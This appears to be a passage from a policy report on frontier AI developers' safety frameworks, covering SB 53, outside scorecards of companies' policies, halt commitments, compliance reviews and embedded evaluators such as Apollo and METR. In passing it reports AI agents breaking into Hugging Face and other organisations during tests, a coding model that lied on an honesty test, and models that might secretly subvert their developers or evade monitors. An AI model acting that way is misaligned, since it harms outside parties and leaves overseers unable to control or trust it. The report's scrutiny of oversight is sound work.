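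The point about other laboratories is accurate, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations. It may affect what a court considers reasonable testing, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They are asking for court orders, not damages.

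### Whether the duty encourages weaker policies

A company that must follow its own policy can avoid breaking the law by promising less. The fine alone gives it little reason to do so. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $1.2 billion by keeping a promise and $300 million by breaking it. One maximum fine under SB 53 would raise the loss from breaking it to $301 million, which is too little to make the developer keep it. But a finding that the developer broke the law could hurt its reputation and support other lawsuits, so its lawyers would have reason to prefer vague commitments.

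Two companies have responded by writing a separate document for the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Codex dispute began. OpenAI describes it as the company's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU code.

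It differs from the *Preparedness Framework* in both directions:

| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
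| Model that is High in cybersecurity | Needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment | No specific safeguard |
| Model that is Critical | Development halts until OpenAI has specified a standard | No halt in development |
| Release when the remaining risk is too great | Not allowed for a High model | "The model is not deployed" without further measures |
| Exit clause for a rival's release | Yes | No |

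The legal document is stronger in some respects. It covers smaller disasters, contains a plain commitment to withhold models, and has no clause that lets OpenAI out of its commitments because of competition. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could foreseeably make that justification fail, which is close to part of a safety case. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

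But OpenAI left out of the legal document the rules that have caused it the most trouble. The document's top tier for cyberattacks is defined almost the same way as Critical, but reaching it does not require OpenAI to halt development. The tier below matches High but does not mention misalignment safeguards, so The Midas Project could not make its February argument from this text. OpenAI instead "tailors" safeguards to each model and decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment".

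The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed to the public, and covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company, which OpenAI could argue was not deployment. That argument would make a claim under SB 53 harder to bring than the one Bonta filed.

This does not prove that the law weakened OpenAI's policy. OpenAI kept the misalignment rule and the halt in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it describes as going beyond current legal requirements. The law also still partly covers that policy after the split. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and it would still risk a penalty if it misled the public about how it handles catastrophic risk. But if it broke one of the stricter rules, it could now argue that the rule was never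 part of its legal framework.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic dropped it two months after the law took effect, but blamed competition and the lack of safeguards strong enough for the higher levels. The commitment was already outside Anthropic's legal document by then, so the law gave the company little reason to withdraw it.

The law probably raised standards for companies that had promised very little, because they now have to publish a framework on the subjects it lists. But it cannot ensure that the contents are any good. Gallagher cites the example of xAI. In August 2025 the company published an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. SB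 53 was not yet in force. Numerical rules are the easiest for the state to enforce under that Act, which gives cautious companies a reason not to write them.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that American companies must follow. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says the freedom SB 53 leaves to developers is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards in advance. That is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company decide whether its halt rule goes into the document that the state can enforce.

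### The proposals of November 2026

At the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for common rules. Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make training and deployment depend on progress in safety. It would restore the kind of ban that New York dropped and extend it to training. A developer could no longer escape the rule by rewriting its policy, but somebody would still have to decide whether safety had improved enough.

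A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, according to Infocom, a Greek technology site that cites TechCrunch. They want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and those limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety methods. They argue that even a system that fully shares human intentions could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand it, and that society should decide how capable to let such systems become.

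Both proposals address the complaint that a careful company falls behind its competitors if it stops alone. But Altman and Brockman do not say what role governments would play. OpenAI published perplexity figures to help create a common measure, but the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Unless a regulator could run the measurement itself, it would depend on each developer to report when its model had reached the limit.

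## How outside assessors rate the policies and their observance

No court has publicly ruled on whether a developer followed its own safety policy, so most of the systematic evidence comes from researchers who grade the policies or the companies. A company can score well for its policy and poorly for its conduct, so the two kinds of score should be read separately.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the text of twelve companies' policies. METR compared the same twelve companies' policies, most recently in December 2025, and listed the elements each contains without giving scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies' conduct against promises they made to the US government, mostly in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI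 Safety Index* (2026) grades policies and conduct together.

| | Stelling and colleagues | METR | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Policies | Policies | Conduct, as disclosed by the companies | Both |
| Sample | 12 companies | 12 companies | 16 companies | 9 companies |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100 per cent | Presence or absence of nine elements | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Grades from seven experts, based on 37 indicators |
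| Result | 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic); median 18 | Conditions for halting deployment in nine policies, for halting development in eight | 13 per cent (Apple) to 83 per cent (OpenAI); mean 53 | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) |
| Evidence up to | Policies of 2025 | December 2025 | 31 December 2024 | 3 June 2026 |

All four assessments predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

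### Scores for what the policies promise

Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the median of 18 per cent partly reflects how young the field is. But a typical company could triple its score, to 54 per cent, by adopting the best existing provision on every criterion.

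Some of those provisions may be easier to write than to carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they publish.

The policies are fairly clear about how companies should decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on this. They are weaker on who could challenge the decision. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored highly for having a board committee that oversees risk. Naver's policy goes further than OpenAI's by giving the final decision to its board or risk management committee. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success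 rate below 1 per cent.

One criterion concerns halting directly. For full marks, a company must promise to pause development or deployment whenever its safeguards fall short of its own standard. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

G42 scored 25 per cent. Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for promising to pause development if security measures are missing, but marked it down because it promises only to restrict deployment if protections against misuse are missing. G42 also did not describe how it would carry out a pause or withdraw a model.

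The scores for all twelve companies can be set beside METR's findings:

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Score for halting (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Yes | Yes | 50 per cent |
| xAI | Yes | No | 50 per cent |
| G42, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25 per cent |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 25 per cent |
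| Magic, NVIDIA | No | Yes | 25 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 10 per cent |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10 per cent |
| Cohere | No | No | 0 per cent |

The assessors disagree most about Google DeepMind, whose loosely worded policy METR credits with both conditions and Stelling and colleagues with almost nothing.

The score for xAI is also hard to explain. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This received twice the score of G42's rule, which uses the word "must". Perhaps xAI gained credit for mentioning a shutdown, since G42 has no plan for withdrawing a model. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped G42 write its policy, but favouritism towards G42 can't explain its lower score. Small differences in score between companies probably mean little.

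The total score is a poor guide to whether a company will withhold a model, because the halting criterion makes up only 3.25 per cent of it (20 per cent of a set of criteria that makes up 65 per cent of one quarter of the total). Anthropic's total of 34 per cent is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pause commitment. If withdrawing that commitment had cut its halting score from 50 per cent to zero, its total would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

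Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two policies. xAI's draft of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version that August. Grok 4, launched between the two, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Google DeepMind first said that it "will" update its safety cases, then that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. A company can have good reasons for such changes, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic did publish its reasons for version 3 of its policy.

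### Scores for what companies did

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score across three indicators was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These scores do not show that their security was poor, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues also point out that this commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

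The method can also give companies too high a score, because it excludes press reports and leaks. The Washington Post's account of hurried safety tests on GPT-4o, for example, could not lower OpenAI's score of 83 per cent. None of the questions covers whether a company withheld a model. The scores are best read as a measure of how openly companies document their efforts. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about a new commitment, for instance six months after making it.

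The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including benchmark results, incidents and a survey of the companies. Its experts grade each company in six areas and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot trace how particular evidence affected the result. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

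Some of the institute's choices are debatable. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, received a D− for its framework, only slightly below the D for xAI, which has one.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a durable alternative. "Weakened or voided" fits all four companies, but the changes differ in size. Anthropic withdrew its general commitment, whereas OpenAI retained its commitment to halt at the Critical threshold but added an exit clause in 2025.

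The index's evidence can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, based on evidence that ended about five weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The institute had recommended, though, that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff began using a model widely, and that it remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It was still unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

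### Meta's and Microsoft's promises to stop

In its first policy, the Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. This was one of the clearest promises in METR's comparison.

Meta's promise was narrower than it sounded. A model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. If a rival's model could already do this, the promise would not apply. OpenAI has to announce when it uses its exit clause, but Meta's exception was part of the threshold.

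On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced this policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous". Under the new framework, a model needs only to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, so Meta's model is no longer automatically exempt when a rival's is equally dangerous. But the sentence about models at the critical threshold no longer includes the words "stop development". In that sentence Meta now promises only to apply the measures listed in a table, so any duty to stop depends on those measures.

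Meta has since applied the new framework to a model at the next level down. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), the model reached the high-risk threshold before Meta added safeguards. Meta then judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every domain and released the model. Stelling and colleagues had criticised the earlier framework for not defining "moderate" risk. As with ChatGPT agent, the safeguards were ready, so the release did not test whether Meta would wait for them.

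Meta's later delay of a Muse model might have been such a test. ETV Bharat reported that in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay over safety and security concerns, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. His remark does not show whether Meta's framework required the delay.

Microsoft grades its models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. For instance, a model is high risk for weapons if it gives someone with a science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known weapon. It is critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Microsoft has promised to pause if it cannot control a risk, but it does not define "meaningful" or "significantly" with a number. It prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers the science of risk assessment immature.

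Microsoft does better on responsibility. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for assigning risks to particular senior executives, for explaining its governance to the public and for internal audit, though its audit score was only 50 per cent. If such rules had applied in 2022, they might have made it clearer who was responsible for testing GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, but they would not necessarily have prevented the test.

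### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read a developer's policy, compare it with earlier versions and see when a system card appeared. They usually cannot read the full capability report or see what the company removed from the public version, and they rarely learn whether anyone objected before the decision. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about some of these matters, including internal deployment and the treatment of whistleblowers, but the answers are self-reported and only five of the nine companies responded.

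*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explores a remedy in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own framework. The review doesn't judge whether the framework is strict enough. It also differs from an ordinary compliance audit, which usually concerns legal duties.

These reviews are most useful when a dispute depends on facts inside the company. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended partly on whether OpenAI's staff had used the model at large scale without safeguards against misalignment. A reviewer with access to the usage records could count the users and check which safeguards were running. For Astra, a reviewer could find out which training runs continued after 7 August and whether OpenAI had written a Critical standard by then. The reviewer could report the answers without publishing the records,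 so the company would not have to reveal its security measures.

A reviewer can only check compliance with rules that are specific enough to be violated. If a policy lets the chief executive decide whether safeguards are sufficient, the reviewer can confirm that the chief executive made a decision, but not that it was right. A company that weakened its policy the week before a launch would still pass the review. The company may also choose and pay its reviewer, and Stelling and colleagues warn that it could pick one without enough expertise or independence.

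Few companies have promised an outside review of whether they follow their own policies. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, covering only procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for outside tests of safeguards and security, but not for an outside check on whether OpenAI follows the framework.

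### The embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator embedded in a company could see more than one who receives a finished report. Dario Amodei proposed embedding such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, the essay also called for coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies.

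According to the Future of Life Institute, by July Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Under the proposal, evaluators inside each company could do part of that verification.

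Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. The blogger thezvi describes the pledge as one of "employee-level access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for an initial phase:

| Assessor | Subject | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
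| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers only that run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a broader assessment of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training stage | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |

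The assessors will have access to material that outsiders normally cannot see, including unreleased models, partly trained versions and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo will test four claims, the first being that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. It will also examine whether models tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

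None of the twelve companies whose 2025 policies Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI's publishing terms for Apollo are more favourable than those policies would suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

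The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, but the records did not show this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but it also lets the company keep some accurate claims out of the report.

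Critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk only to certain people. All the engagements are short. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

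Three former OpenAI safety researchers objected more strongly, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access in Balesni's last week at OpenAI. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They may therefore have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and knew how such collaborations ran.

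Goodfire's independence is also questionable. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

OpenAI defends the terms as a balance between deep access and the need for security, confidentiality and independent assessments. It notes that the industry has no standard rules for embedded assessors. The security concern is genuine, since anyone with access to an unreleased model could leak it. But it is a stronger reason to vet assessors carefully and control access to the weights than to limit which employees they may question.

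Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge depends on what follows the pilots. As thezvi notes, none of the first assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would come closer to a compliance review because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

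The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports do not fill this gap either, because they comment on a document the company has already written. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could follow a decision as the company made it.

### What the White House Accord adds

OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, not Altman's pledge. Thezvi finds that claim plausible but worries that the company is replacing a stronger promise with a weaker one.

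President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. It therefore extends outside scrutiny to companies that had not joined the September pledges on embedded evaluators. A board committee could also make it clearer who is responsible at Google and xAI, whose policies named no decision body.

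The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it sets no penalty for a company that gives its auditor too little access. The auditor's value will depend on whether it can see the reports behind a release and publish a finding that the company broke its own policy.
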